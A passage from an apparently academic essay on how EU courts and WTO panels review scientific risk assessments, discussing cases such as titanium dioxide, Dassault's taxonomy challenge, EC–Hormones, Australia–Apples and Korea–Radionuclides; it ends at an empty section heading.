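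Bailleux is right that relevance is partly a scientific question. No judge would annul a classification because the committee ignored an irrelevant factor, such as the colour of the rats' cages. To see why ignoring clumping is different, a judge has to understand how density enters the calculation.

But deciding that a factor matters is a smaller step than deciding what follows from it. A judge can know that clumps take up more room without knowing how much more, or whether the difference is large enough to discredit the study. The judge can often also rely on the regulator's own experts for that first step, and in this case the committee knew about clumping. Bailleux's argument is strongest where only the challenger's experts think a factor is relevant, because the judge then has to choose between experts before finding that the regulator omitted a relevant factor.

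He concludes that courts should be more open about reviewing the substance. He would treat an assessment as manifestly wrong if it defies logic or departs from mainstream scientific opinion, and leave genuine scientific controversies to the agencies. The titanium dioxide case is easy under this test, since he takes it as settled that clumps occupy more space and that overload affects the reliability of such studies. The test would be much harder to apply in a young field, where scientists may not have formed a mainstream opinion yet.

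Michał Krajewski, who works for the European Ombudsman but wrote in a personal capacity, argues for restraint in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*. Krajewski points out that EU judges are generalists and that some specialist knowledge is tacit, meaning that specialists cannot easily convey it to outsiders. A judge who checks whether an expert's reasoning is consistent may therefore miss a flaw that another expert would spot at once. The judge could presumably also see a gap where specialists see ordinary practice. Krajewski warns that long passages in a judgment do not necessarily mean that the review was thorough.

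Krajewski cites other, more optimistic scholars who think judges can scrutinise scientific reasoning because it is only a more refined version of everyday thinking. He doubts that this holds for questions as complex and politically charged as the safety of genetically modified organisms, and he expects the same difficulty when the EU regulates the risks of AI.

He also reports a concern that, because the rules on standing are restrictive, EU judges mostly see scientific information provided by the regulated industries. The titanium dioxide case is consistent with this. Trade associations for chemicals and paints supported the companies, and no health or environmental group appears among the named parties. However, France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden, Slovenia and the European Chemicals Agency all supported the Commission.

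Krajewski would rather improve transparency and participation outside the courts than have judges examine the science more closely. His doubts about judges are also a reason to prefer the Court of Justice's approach to the General Court's, since checking whether a committee addressed a point takes less expertise than checking whether it was right. But a committee could satisfy a purely formal check with one sentence saying that it had considered clumping and found it unimportant. Judges would then have to either accept the sentence or review the science again by asking whether it was a good enough answer.

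### Business jets and the missing fuel

The General Court has continued to annul decisions for manifest error since the 2025 ruling. *Dassault Aviation v Commission* (June 2026) concerned the EU's "taxonomy", a list of criteria for which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable. Companies whose activities qualify may get better terms from banks and investors, but the taxonomy does not ban anything.

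In 2023 the Commission set criteria under which aircraft manufacturing could qualify as a "transitional" activity, meaning one that helps to reduce emissions where fully green alternatives do not yet exist. It excluded aircraft for private or commercial business aviation because they emit more carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre than other forms of transport. Dassault, the French maker of business jets, challenged the exclusion.

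The law firm Jones Day writes on Mondaq that the court found several faults in the Commission's reasoning. The Commission had assumed that trains and cars were lower-carbon alternatives to business jets, although they do not offer the same speed and flexibility. It had also judged aircraft manufacturing using a measure of emissions from flying. Finally, it had ignored the fact that business jets can run on sustainable aviation fuels, although it took this into account for commercial aircraft. The court called that omission "manifestly arbitrary".

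The omitted fuel is an easier case for judges than the clumped particles. The Commission had already treated sustainable fuels as relevant to airliners, so the judges only had to notice that it had not applied the same reasoning to the other kind of aircraft. They did not need their own view on whether those fuels matter for emissions. The point about passenger-kilometres is mainly legal, since it depends on which activity the taxonomy is supposed to assess.

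The point about trains and cars is more debatable. Whether a train can replace a business jet depends on the journey and the value of the passenger's time, and the Commission might argue that judges should leave this judgment to it. The court could answer that it faulted an unsupported assumption and did not decide the question itself, much as Bailleux reads the General Court's ruling on particle density. The Commission was entitled to appeal, and the Court of Justice could then decide whether that answer is good enough.

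Dassault won, but the court annulled the whole section on aircraft manufacturing, including the criteria for airliners. The Commission must now write new criteria if it wants any aircraft manufacturing to qualify under the taxonomy. The ruling may lead to more cases, because the court accepted that a company can sue when its taxonomy status affects its sustainability reporting and financing conditions.

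### Nuclear power and the risk of severe accidents

Nine months before the *Dassault* ruling, the same court upheld another part of the taxonomy. In 2022 the Commission had allowed some nuclear and fossil gas projects to qualify as sustainable under certain conditions. Austria, supported by Luxembourg, challenged this, and the General Court dismissed the case on 10 September 2025 in *Austria v Commission*. Like the *Dassault* judgment, this ruling was open to appeal.

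Under the taxonomy, an activity must contribute substantially to an environmental objective without significantly harming any of the others. Austria argued that the Commission had underestimated the dangers of nuclear power. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the court found that the Commission had taken sufficient account of the risks from normal operation, serious reactor accidents and high-level radioactive waste. It added that the Commission did not have to demand more protection than existing rules required.

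The Commission could therefore rely on existing nuclear safety law for a rare but catastrophic risk, and did not have to design its own stricter safeguards. In *Pfizer*, the court upheld a precautionary ban. The Austrian case suggests that EU institutions may also decide against further restrictions, at least where they have examined the danger and other laws already address it.

Austria also argued that droughts and other climate hazards would affect nuclear plants, but the court found these arguments "too speculative". This resembles the rule against purely hypothetical risks in *Pfizer*, except that here the court was rejecting a government's case for more precaution. Thin evidence seems to count against whoever challenges the regulator's decision, whether they think it was too strict or too lenient.

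Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy and natural gas* describes how the Commission used reports from its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, took advice from several expert groups, drafted an impact assessment and consulted the public. Austria claimed that investment in nuclear power would slow the spread of renewable energy. The Commission had research suggesting otherwise, and the court deferred to the Commission's judgment.

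The Commission also did not consider uranium mining and fuel transport, or the risks of war, sabotage and nuclear proliferation. The court held that it did not have to, just as it did not have to for other ways of generating energy. For gas, the Commission could likewise leave out methane leaks elsewhere in the supply chain. In this case the scope of the Commission's task decided what it had to consider, even though the possibility of an attack may seem relevant to whether a nuclear plant is environmentally safe. A challenger who points to an omission must therefore also show that the regulator had a duty to consider the missing factor.

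On the same day, the court dismissed challenges by environmental groups to the taxonomy's treatment of bioenergy, plastics and wind power. Linklaters reports that in the bioenergy case the court found no evidence that the Commission had relied on unreliable science or ignored relevant findings. In the wind case, the court accepted that the Commission could use qualitative criteria instead of setting a numerical limit on carbon dioxide.

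These cases suggest that a regulator is more likely to lose by ignoring a relevant factor than by weighing it in a way that other experts dispute. The committee on titanium dioxide and the Commission in *Dassault* each lost over a point they knew about but did not address properly. The Commission won against Austria on questions that were at least as controversial, but where it could show how it had reached its conclusions. The institutions in *Pfizer* also won after explaining why they disagreed with their own scientific committee. A handful of rulings cannot prove a general rule, and *Dassault* rested partly on the use of the wrong measure. Still, the pattern fits the Court of Justice's requirement that an authority show it actually exercised its discretion.

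The older cases count against a general bias towards industry, because the courts upheld restrictions on virginiamycin, MMT, fenarimol and neonicotinoids over the manufacturers' objections. The newer rulings on titanium dioxide, business jets, nuclear and gas, bioenergy and wind all suited the industries concerned, whether the court annulled the decision or upheld it. That could reflect industry's advantage in supplying evidence, one of the worries Krajewski reports. But the nuclear and gas, bioenergy and wind rulings have a simpler explanation, because the Commission had decided to include these activities in the taxonomy and the judges deferred to it. If the Commission had excluded nuclear power after an equally careful study of severe accidents, the same deference would have made that decision hard to overturn.

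## What must a WTO panel do when it reviews a risk assessment?

EU judges built their standard of review case by case, whereas WTO panels start from a short instruction in a treaty. Under Article 11 of the Understanding on dispute settlement, a panel should make "an objective assessment of the matter before it", including the facts. The article does not mention science. The WTO's Appellate Body worked out much of what this means for scientific evidence in two disputes over Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), it ruled that panels should neither redo the regulator's assessment nor defer to it totally. In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), it set out which checks panels should make and reversed a panel that had tried to determine whether the science was right.

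### Why the Appellate Body refused a "reasonableness" standard

The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then called at the WTO, asked for more deference in both cases. In 1998 it proposed a "reasonableness" standard for all highly complex factual questions, including assessments of health risks from toxins and contaminants. The Appellate Body refused. It reasoned that when governments signed the SPS Agreement, they gave some powers to the WTO and kept others, and that the standard of review had to reflect that balance. In its view, Article 11 already expressed the right standard.

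For findings of fact, that standard was "neither *de novo* review as such, nor 'total deference'". Panels were "poorly suited" to redoing a regulator's scientific work. But a panel that accepted a national authority's findings without question would not be making an objective assessment.

The anti-dumping agreement helps explain the refusal. In that agreement, governments wrote a deferential standard for panels. They wrote nothing similar for food safety, so a tribunal that supplied one would arguably have changed what they had agreed to. In the later case, the United States added that the EC was confusing the standard of review with the application of the law to the facts. As in the food dye example, a law that requires only modest evidence does not call for a less careful review.

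The 1998 formula gave panels very little guidance beyond what to avoid. When the dispute returned, the EC argued that a panel should ask only whether there was any "reasonable scientific basis" for the measure. The United States and Canada objected. Australia, a third party, suggested "considerable deference (but not total deference)" and wanted the panel to ask whether the EC's risk assessment was an objective and credible view from a qualified and respected source.

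The Appellate Body recalled its earlier refusal and did not adopt the EC's new wording either. But the test it then described is close to Australia's and gave the EC much of what it wanted. The main difference is that the EC's version might have let a government win by producing one respectable study, whereas the Appellate Body's test also requires the government's conclusions to follow from the study and justify the measure.

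### What counts as a risk assessment

Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment. For additives and contaminants in food, this means evaluating the "potential" for harmful effects on health. The Appellate Body held in 1998 that "potential" refers to possibility, a lower bar than probability. It did not require the risk to be quantified or to reach a minimum degree, but it did require the risk to be "ascertainable". This requirement excludes the theoretical uncertainty that science can never remove, much as *Pfizer* excludes purely hypothetical risks.

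The assessment must also address the specific risk at issue. The EC lost in 1998 because its studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones and did not address the residues in meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body confirmed this requirement in 2008 and noted that regulators could meet it by testing laboratory animals and extrapolating to humans, since feeding people a suspected toxin would be unethical.

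Within these limits, governments have some choice about what to investigate. They may use a risk assessment by another government or an international organisation. They may also study "risk in human societies as they actually exist", which includes what happens when farmers misuse a drug. The Appellate Body found that the 2008 panel had mishandled the EC's evidence of misuse. The EC's scientists had reported that farmers often seemed to misplace or repeat hormone implants, which could put highly contaminated meat into the food chain.

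A government's chosen level of protection can also affect the assessment. A government that wants more safety than an international standard provides may need research that was not done for that standard. The Appellate Body accepted this, but said the chosen level must not make the assessment less rigorous or determine its results in advance.

### The four checks

In paragraph 590 of the WTO report, the Appellate Body said that the government assesses the risk and the panel reviews that assessment. A panel that assesses the risk itself is conducting de novo review and exceeds its functions under Article 11. The panel must determine whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the assessment, not whether it is correct.

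Paragraph 591 breaks the review into four tasks:

1. Identify the scientific basis on which the government adopted the measure.
2. Verify that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source.
3. Check that the government's reasoning from the evidence is objective and coherent, so that the evidence gives its conclusions sufficient support.
4. Decide whether the results of the risk assessment "sufficiently warrant" the measure.

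Suppose a government bans a food dye because two of five rat studies found liver tumours. A panel would review the government's risk assessment without deciding whether the dye causes cancer. It would start with the two studies and what the government's toxicologists wrote about them, checking that the researchers were qualified and had used sound methods. It would then examine how the toxicologists reasoned from tumours in rats to a danger for people, who eat far less of the dye, and would presumably check how they had dealt with the three negative studies. Finally, it would ask whether a possible risk of liver cancer is a good enough reason for a ban.

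The phrase "sufficiently warrant" comes from the 1998 ruling, in which the Appellate Body explained that the assessment's results must "reasonably support" the measure. The measure must have a rational relationship to the assessment but need not conform to it exactly. The country's chosen level of protection probably matters most, because a slight risk may reasonably support a ban in a country that wants no avoidable exposure but may not in one that has chosen to tolerate slight risks.

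Cho (2009), in *United States—Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC-Hormones Dispute*, refers to his earlier argument that WTO tribunals should avoid "substantive" rulings on risk science and enforce only governments' procedural obligations. The four checks do not limit panels to procedure. A panel can identify the scientific basis by reading the file, but it needs some understanding of a study to decide whether the study supports a conclusion.

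### What must minority science still show?

A government may rely on scientists who are in the minority. In 1998 the Appellate Body observed that responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected sources, especially where the risk is life-threatening and people see it as a clear and imminent threat. In 2008 it made this rule part of the standard of review, so a panel may not reject a measure merely because most scientists disagree with its scientific basis.

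The minority's work must still have "the necessary scientific and methodological rigour to be considered reputable science". It must count as legitimate science by the standards of the relevant scientific community, even if other scientists do not accept its conclusions. A toxicologist who finds tumours in a properly controlled experiment could meet this condition even if most of her colleagues interpret the tumours differently. Without a control group, her study would not meet it, however good her reputation.

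In real disputes, bad science is often hard to tell from ordinary disagreement, since scientists may reject a conclusion because they distrust the method behind it. In the titanium dioxide case, for example, the dispute over whether the pigment causes cancer was largely about whether the rats had inhaled too much dust for the experiment to mean anything. A majority could sincerely believe that the minority's work falls below professional standards. The panel would then have to decide whether the work was unsound or the scientists simply disagreed, and the Appellate Body did not explain how.

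Under the SPS Agreement, panels should seek expert advice in scientific disputes. According to the Appellate Body (paragraph 592), a panel may ask experts for help with all four checks. It may not ask them whether they would have carried out the risk assessment in the same way or reached the same conclusions, because that is not for the panel to decide either.

In the food dye case, a panel could therefore ask a toxicologist whether the two positive studies used accepted methods, and whether a careful scientist could infer a risk to people from them. It could not ask whether she herself thinks the dye is dangerous, so she may have to say that a colleague's conclusion is defensible even though she believes it is wrong.

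### Six experts and one hormone

After losing in 1998, the EC paid for 17 new studies of the six hormones. Its Scientific Committee on Veterinary Measures relating to Public Health published an Opinion on the risks in 1999 and reviewed it in 2000 and again in 2002, once all 17 studies were complete. In 2003 the EC adopted a new directive that permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β, a natural sex hormone. The directive also provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones, relying on Article 5.7's rule for insufficient evidence.

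The United States and Canada thought the new ban was no better than the old one, so they kept their retaliatory trade sanctions. The EC responded by bringing a case against them.

The United States argued that the amounts of hormone were trivial. According to the US Trade Representative's appeal brief, *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (2008), a person can produce about 2,000 times more oestradiol in a day than a 250-gram serving of meat from treated cattle contains. The brief also gives figures of 3 to 17 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of oestradiol per gram of meat from treated steers and 120 to 200 picograms per gram of egg.

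Those comparisons are less reassuring if oestradiol is genotoxic, meaning that it damages DNA. If the hormone promotes cancer only through its normal hormonal activity, there should be a threshold of intake below which it is safe. If it also damages DNA, there may be no such threshold, and even a small extra dose could add some risk.

The EC's committee took the second view. In its 1999 Opinion, it cited several studies and concluded that some of the substances the body converts oestradiol into are directly or indirectly genotoxic. It inferred that the hormone might start tumours as well as help them grow, that nobody could set a threshold, and that any excess exposure from meat was a potential risk, particularly to children before puberty. In the 2002 Opinion, it wrote that "convincing data" had since confirmed the genotoxic potential.

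The panel put 62 written questions to six scientists and then questioned them at a meeting. It consulted them individually to hear minority views. On some questions it followed the majority. Where the experts differed too much for that, it accepted whichever view seemed most specific to the question and best supported by arguments and evidence.

The Appellate Body concluded that the panel had surveyed its experts and "somewhat peremptorily decided what it considered to be the best science". A court deciding why a bridge collapsed might reasonably do that, but the panel did not have to decide whether oestradiol in beef causes cancer. The panel had defended its approach by saying that it could not evaluate the scientific data itself, so it had asked the experts to evaluate the EC's Opinions and the science behind them. The Appellate Body replied that neither the panel nor its experts were supposed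 to evaluate whether the risk assessment was correct.

The panel should have begun with the 1999 and 2002 Opinions. It should have identified the studies on which the committee based its conclusion about genotoxicity, checked that they came from respected and qualified sources, and examined whether the committee had reasoned objectively and coherently from them. It should then have done the same for the committee's conclusion that nobody could set a threshold. The experts could have helped at each point. Instead, the panel mostly summarized the experts' opinions in its reasoning. It did not mention the studies of genotoxicity in its analysis or explain why it thought them irrelevant.

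### What the panel did with the testimony

Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London, told the panel that there was no good evidence that oestradiol is genotoxic in living animals, as opposed to cells in a laboratory, or that it causes cancer by damaging DNA. He thought the evidence pointed the other way. The panel relied on his view. The Appellate Body objected that the panel had tried to establish whether scientists in general accepted the theory, when it should have examined whether the EC had evidence for it from a respected and qualified source.

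Two other experts gave testimony that seemed to help the EC. One of them, Vincent Cogliano, told the panel that the two sides' claims reflected different views of how genotoxic substances work. The EC claimed that no threshold could be identified, while the United States and Canada claimed that a threshold existed and that meat residues fell below it. In his opinion, the scientific evidence had demonstrated neither claim, and each side was interpreting the data with its own assumptions. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have considered whether his testimony showed that the EC's position had some acceptance among scientists.

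However, Cogliano's testimony does not clearly favour the EC. The United States could argue that if the evidence had not ruled out a threshold, the EC's conclusion lacked sufficient support. The EC could answer that scientists must assume something when data are lacking, and that its assumption was as respectable as its opponents'. The Appellate Body did not choose between these arguments, but it complained that the panel had ignored the testimony, which suggests that it took the EC's answer seriously.

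Another expert, Dr Guttenplan, was more helpful to the EC. He pointed to evidence that a product of oestradiol binds to DNA in cultured cells and in mouse skin, and said the evidence had become much stronger. He also thought that the oestrogen children take in from treated meat before puberty might be within a factor of ten of what their bodies produce each day, whereas the American figure was 2,000. He thought the EC had done "a thorough job" of identifying the potential for harm, but that the evidence that harm would actually occur was "weak".

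The panel quoted or summarised much of this material, then reached its conclusions without explaining why the material did not support the EC. It did reply to some of the points when the parties commented on its draft. For instance, it said that the SPS Agreement requires the assessor to examine whether residues in meat could cause a potential harm, not just to identify the harm. That reply was fair but incomplete. The Appellate Body agreed that the assessment had to be specific, but Guttenplan seemed to think that the EC had examined whether residues could cause the harm. Since the EC was entitled to rely on minority views, the panel had to explain why his testimony did not help it.

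The hardest part of the ruling to accept is the Appellate Body's holding that it was not the panel's task, and still less the experts', to determine whether there was an appreciable risk of cancer from oestradiol residues in treated meat. Boobis, Guttenplan and a third expert, Jacques Boisseau, had all told the panel that there was no appreciable risk. The experts who answered the question could not guarantee zero risk, but thought the actual risk too small to calculate.

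The EC's declared aim of "no (avoidable) risk" helps explain the Appellate Body's position. A government with that aim may want to prevent a risk that experts consider negligible. It would still need evidence of more than theoretical uncertainty, and a panel could presumably ask its experts whether the studies in the Opinions provided that evidence.

The Appellate Body found that the panel had failed to make the objective assessment that Article 11 requires, because it had applied the wrong standard of review and effectively disregarded testimony that might have helped the EC. The United States and Canada argued that the panel had only used its discretion to weigh the evidence, but the Appellate Body disagreed because applying the wrong standard is a legal error.

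The EC might still have lost under a proper review. The Appellate Body accepted that the panel had appropriately phrased one of its main conclusions as a finding that the evidence in the Opinions did not support the EC's claim about genotoxicity, but it faulted how the panel reached that conclusion. Another panel could have studied the same Opinions, asked the experts permissible questions, and decided that experiments on cells and mouse skin could not support a conclusion about beef.

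### Experts who had already taken a position

The Appellate Body also found that two of the panel's six experts, Boisseau and Boobis, should not have advised it on the EC's risk assessment. Both had served on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), whose evaluations were the basis for the international standards on these hormones. When JECFA evaluated oestradiol in 1999, Boisseau chaired the session and Boobis was a joint rapporteur. The EC had based much of its case on the limitations of JECFA's work, so the panel was asking them to judge a criticism of their own committee.

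Boisseau's answers illustrate the problem. When the panel asked what evidence would show that the hormones could harm consumers, he replied that it would take data showing that JECFA's acceptable daily intakes were not conservative enough, and that people who ate treated meat would exceed them. He was treating JECFA's approach as the benchmark, although the EC disputed its validity.

Boisseau and Boobis had considerable influence. Boisseau answered 59 of the panel's 62 questions and Boobis 45, while Cogliano answered 12. The Appellate Body found that Boisseau and Boobis were disqualified by their direct part in evaluations at the centre of the dispute. By consulting them, the panel had infringed the EC's right to a fair process and, for that reason too, had breached Article 11. The Appellate Body stressed that both men were highly qualified and that it expected experts to hold strong views.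 It also rejected the EC's complaint about Boobis's links to pharmaceutical companies, because the EC had no evidence connecting those companies to the hormones or to veterinary drugs.

This rule could be difficult to follow in a small field, because the people who know most about a substance have often helped to write an assessment of it. International organisations and the parties had suggested 71 experts to the panel, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent their details. All but one of them drew an objection from at least one party. The Appellate Body acknowledged the difficulty but held that it could not justify an unfair consultation.

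### Who had to prove what?

The burden of proof was unusually confusing because the EC was both defending its ban and bringing the complaint. It argued that the United States and Canada had to lift their sanctions because it had replaced the illegal ban with a lawful one. The panel began by presuming that the EC had complied in good faith. It then found that the two sides' presumptions of good faith had "neutralized" each other, and said it had weighed all the evidence.

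The Appellate Body found that the panel had allocated the burden of proof wrongly. A government can adopt a measure in good faith and still break the rules, so good faith did not show that the new ban complied. The panel should have required the EC to describe the new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the faults found in 1998. The Appellate Body also had trouble working out which side the panel had expected to prove each allegation. The evidence was so contested that the burden of proof could have decided the case.

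### Neither cleared nor condemned

The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that the permanent ban on oestradiol-treated meat was incompatible with Article 5.1, but made no finding of its own on whether the ban was consistent with the SPS Agreement. The Appellate Body can complete a panel's analysis only if the panel's factual findings or the undisputed facts are sufficient. Here the panel's analysis had too many flaws and the parties disputed too many of the facts.

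The WTO's members adopted the report on 14 November 2008, two days after the United States submitted a paper setting out its concerns, according to documents that Cho cites. Cho also lists a commentary by Markus Böckenförde subtitled "The WTO Refuses to Reject Either the EC Ban or Canadian/US Trade Sanctions". Four years after the EC requested consultations in November 2004, the governments knew how a panel should review the evidence on oestradiol but still had no valid ruling on whether that evidence was good enough.

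## How much deference have panels and arbitrators shown since 2008?

In 2008 the Appellate Body told panels to review a government's risk assessment instead of carrying out their own. Two years later, Australia relied on that ruling to defend its restrictions on New Zealand apples, and lost. In 2019 South Korea won an appeal over its restrictions on Japanese fish after the Fukushima disaster because the panel had misapplied South Korea's safety goal. The Appellate Body did not endorse the country's science. In 2025 an arbitration tribunal accepted the science behind a British fishing ban but found part of the ban unlawful. Governments in these cases had the most latitude in choosing a goal, and much less in explaining how they got from the evidence to a conclusion.

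### Apples, midges and fire blight

Australia kept New Zealand apples out for about ninety years, mainly for fear of fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. By the time New Zealand brought its WTO case, Australia was willing in principle to admit the apples, but only under conditions that it justified with a long import risk analysis. The analysis covered fire blight and other pests, including the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly whose larvae damage leaves.

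For fire blight, the Australian analysts divided importation into eight steps and estimated how likely the bacteria were to get through. They combined these estimates into an overall probability of importation of 3.9%. They then estimated how likely the disease was to reach a host plant, establish itself and spread, and scored the damage it would do to plants and the economy. The WTO Appellate Body's report in *Australia–Apples* (2010) records that the panel found too little evidence for the estimates at four of the eight importation steps. New Zealand failed to make its case on two others.

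Under the 2008 ruling, a government may rely on minority scientific views as long as the relevant scientific community would regard them as legitimate. Australia's main argument on appeal was that the same rule should apply to the intermediate estimates its own experts had made. If a probability fell within a range that scientists could consider legitimate, Australia argued, the panel would have to accept it.

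The Appellate Body refused, and in paragraph 224 it separated the scientific work a risk assessor relies on from the conclusions the assessor draws. A panel checks only whether the scientific work is legitimate, but it must check whether the evidence sufficiently supports the conclusions. Expert judgment counts as part of the conclusions. In the food dye example, a panel would be lenient towards the published rat studies and stricter about the agency's own estimate of how many people the dye will harm.

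Australia said its experts used their judgment where evidence was limited or the biology was naturally variable. The Appellate Body did not object to that in itself. But the experts had sometimes relied on judgment when evidence was available, and the analysis gave little indication of how they had turned long discussions of biology into a number. Australia replied that international plant-health standards required it only to identify where it had used expert judgment and what uncertainty had made this necessary. The Appellate Body read the same standards as requiring governments to document the whole process, so the experts should have explained how they reached their estimates.

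Scientific uncertainty was not much of an excuse for governments either. The Appellate Body had already held in *Australia–Salmon* (1998) that "unknown and uncertain elements" do not release a government from the requirements for a risk assessment. Australia had produced a partly numerical assessment instead of adopting provisional measures under Article 5.7, and the Appellate Body took this as a sign that Australia had some confidence in the evidence. Regulators may therefore invite closer review if they attach probabilities to guesses and cannot explain where the probabilities came from.

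Australia also argued that the panel should have asked whether any of the flaws was serious enough to undermine confidence in the whole analysis. The Appellate Body held that a panel may consider the flaws together. A panel can therefore reject a risk assessment because of several modest errors, even if none of them would have been enough on its own.

The panel faulted the analysis even on a point where its own experts broadly agreed with Australia. The analysts had rated the overall consequences of fire blight "high". Two of the experts, Tom Deckers and Jean-Pierre Paulin, also called them high, although Deckers added that some Australian regions lack the right climate for the disease, and Paulin was thinking of its international consequences. The panel nevertheless found that the evidence did not support some of the individual scores behind the rating. The Appellate Body accepted this finding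 but said the panel's reasoning would have been clearer had it addressed the two experts' statements.

A panel that reviews a regulator's reasoning rather than its conclusion can therefore reject an analysis even when the panel's experts agree with the conclusion. Under the hormones ruling, it can also uphold an analysis that most of its experts doubt.

### How often does a "negligible" event happen?

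The easiest error to follow concerned events that Australia called "negligible", meaning that they would almost certainly not occur. The analysts gave these events a probability between zero and one in a million. They treated every value in that range as equally likely (a uniform distribution), so the average was one in two million.

If New Zealand exported 100 million apples a year (an invented figure) and the one-in-two-million probability applied to each apple, the model would predict about 50 "negligible" events a year. The panel found that this range, combined with the uniform distribution, overestimated how often such events would happen, even though one of the importation steps rated "negligible" had otherwise seemed to it coherent and objective.

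One of the panel's experts, Ricardo Sgrillo, thought the analysts should have used a triangular distribution, which gives more weight to a most likely value. That change alone would not have helped much, because the upper limit was the bigger problem. Even with a most likely value of zero, a triangular distribution between zero and one in a million has an average of one in three million, so the model would still predict about 33 events a year.

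Another expert, Gritta Schrader, said a uniform distribution can be useful when uncertainty is high and nobody can identify a most likely value. Australia complained that the panel had overlooked this, but the Appellate Body did not read the panel as rejecting uniform distributions in general. A regulator can still use one if the range matches its own description of the event.

The Appellate Body upheld the panel's findings on fire blight, the midge and the general measures linked to them. New Zealand welcomed the outcome in December 2010 and said that all 16 Australian measures at issue had been found inconsistent with the SPS Agreement (University of Reading, 2010). Australia ended its ban on New Zealand apples the following year (Lewis, 2011).

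### Why should panels be stricter about reasoning than about science?

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel criticises both rulings in *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef*. She argues that the Appellate Body has not given a convincing reason why panels should defer as much as they do and no more. She draws on social scientists' findings about the limits of science-based risk assessment.

*Australia–Apples* shows that panels' lack of expertise and the risk of protectionism would each explain only half of the standard of review. The Appellate Body says that panels should not redo the science because they are not well suited to it. But estimating how likely bacteria are to survive on an apple also takes science, so a panel's lack of expertise would seem to be a reason to defer to that estimate too. If the reason for strict review is instead that governments might be protecting their farmers,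 it is odd to let them choose their evidence from a minority of scientists.

The Appellate Body gives the best reply in paragraphs 225 to 229 of the apples report. Panels still have to decide whether a measure has a "rational or objective relationship" with the evidence, and they can do so only by following how the risk assessor used the evidence to reach each conclusion. The Australian analysis offered no separate reasoning for its final conclusions, so a panel unable to examine the intermediate steps would have had "virtually no basis" for deciding whether the analysis met the SPS Agreement's requirements.

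This is a decent argument, and it works well for the "negligible" range. It takes no knowledge of bacteria to see that an event that almost certainly won't happen should not happen 50 times a year. The argument is weaker for the damage scores. There the panel relied on Paulin, who had called the most severe scores too high, exaggerated or unrealistic. Asking an expert whether a score is exaggerated is very close to asking what score he would have given, which the 2008 ruling does not allow. The Appellate Body was satisfied because Paulin had explained why the evidence did not support particular scores and the panel had not proposed its own. In practice, though, a regulator might struggle to tell an expert who reviews its reasoning from one who simply disagrees with it.

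The reply also leaves open how much support is "sufficient". The Appellate Body has explained why panels must read the reasoning, but not how strictly they should judge it, so Peel's criticism still holds in part.

### South Korea's three-part safety goal

A government with a sound risk assessment can still lose under Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement. The article prohibits a measure if a reasonably available alternative would restrict trade significantly less and still achieve the government's chosen level of protection. The panel in the apples case was wary of deciding this question itself and repeatedly said that it must avoid de novo review. The Appellate Body called this caution "misplaced", in a passage quoted by the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Australia* (2010). The warning against de novo review applies when a panel reviews a government's risk assessment. But the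 complaining government proposes the alternative measure, and the importing country may never have assessed it, so the panel may have nothing to defer to.

Panels therefore examine the facts about an alternative quite closely, but they must compare it with the level of protection the importing government has chosen. In *Korea–Radionuclides* (2019), Korea won because the panel had not made this comparison properly.

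After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, South Korea restricted imports of Japanese fish and required extra tests for radioactive substances. Japan proposed that Korea should test only for caesium and reject products with more than 100 becquerels per kilogram. The accident had released more caesium than any other radioactive substance it considered, so Japan argued that a low caesium reading would also keep the others under control. Korean consumers would then receive less than 1 millisievert of radiation a year from food. (Becquerels measure how radioactive something is, and millisieverts measure the dose that a person receives.)

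Korea's goal was more complicated than a dose limit. The Canon Institute for Global Studies (2019), drawing on an analysis by Tsuyoshi Kawase, lists its three elements:

- radioactivity in food at the levels found in the ordinary environment
- contamination "as low as reasonably achievable"
- a dose of no more than 1 millisievert a year

The panel acknowledged all of this, but reasoned that when a government sets a numerical limit for contaminants, products below the limit will normally satisfy its goal. Korea used the limit of 1 millisievert a year for food in general, and had said it adopted the figure to quantify the highest exposure it would accept. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report, the panel concluded that Japan would meet its burden if it showed that caesium testing would keep the dose "below 1 mSv/year".

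Under this reading, the maximum dose became the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consumers would receive 0.8 millisieverts a year with caesium testing and 0.1 with Korea's restrictions. Both doses are below the limit. But if Korea can reasonably achieve 0.1, then 0.8 is not "as low as reasonably achievable", and a panel that checks only the limit will miss the difference. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding because the panel had not properly considered the other two elements.

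The panel's reasoning was plausible, since Japan could fairly ask why its fish had to meet a stricter standard if Korea tolerated up to 1 millisievert from food in general. But Korea could answer that a maximum is a safeguard for the worst case, and that a government may still want to avoid contamination from a nuclear accident when it can do so at a reasonable cost.

The Appellate Body also overturned the panel's finding that Korea had discriminated against Japan. The panel had focused on the contamination measured in food and gave too little attention to conditions in Japan's territory that might contaminate food later. Hongbum So (2020), in *Korea*, treats the meaning of "territory" as one of the main legal issues and notes that the restrictions stayed in place.

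Malay Mail (2019) reported that the appeal considered only how the panel had interpreted WTO rules, not contamination levels or the right level of consumer protection, so the ruling did not show that Japanese fish was dangerous. Brewster and Fischer, in *Fishy SPS Measures?*, describe Korea's victory as "based on procedure". The outcome was procedural, but the ruling still matters for future disputes because a government may combine a numerical limit with aims that are hard to measure, and a panel must take account of both.

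Governments could abuse this by describing their goals vaguely, and those that want to keep a restriction have some incentive to do so. Japan could measure caesium in fish, but it would find it much harder to prove that contamination was as low as Korea could reasonably achieve, since that depends partly on what Korea considers reasonable. Japan did not rely on Article 5.1, but if a complainant does, the government still needs a risk assessment.

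### Avocados and genetically engineered corn

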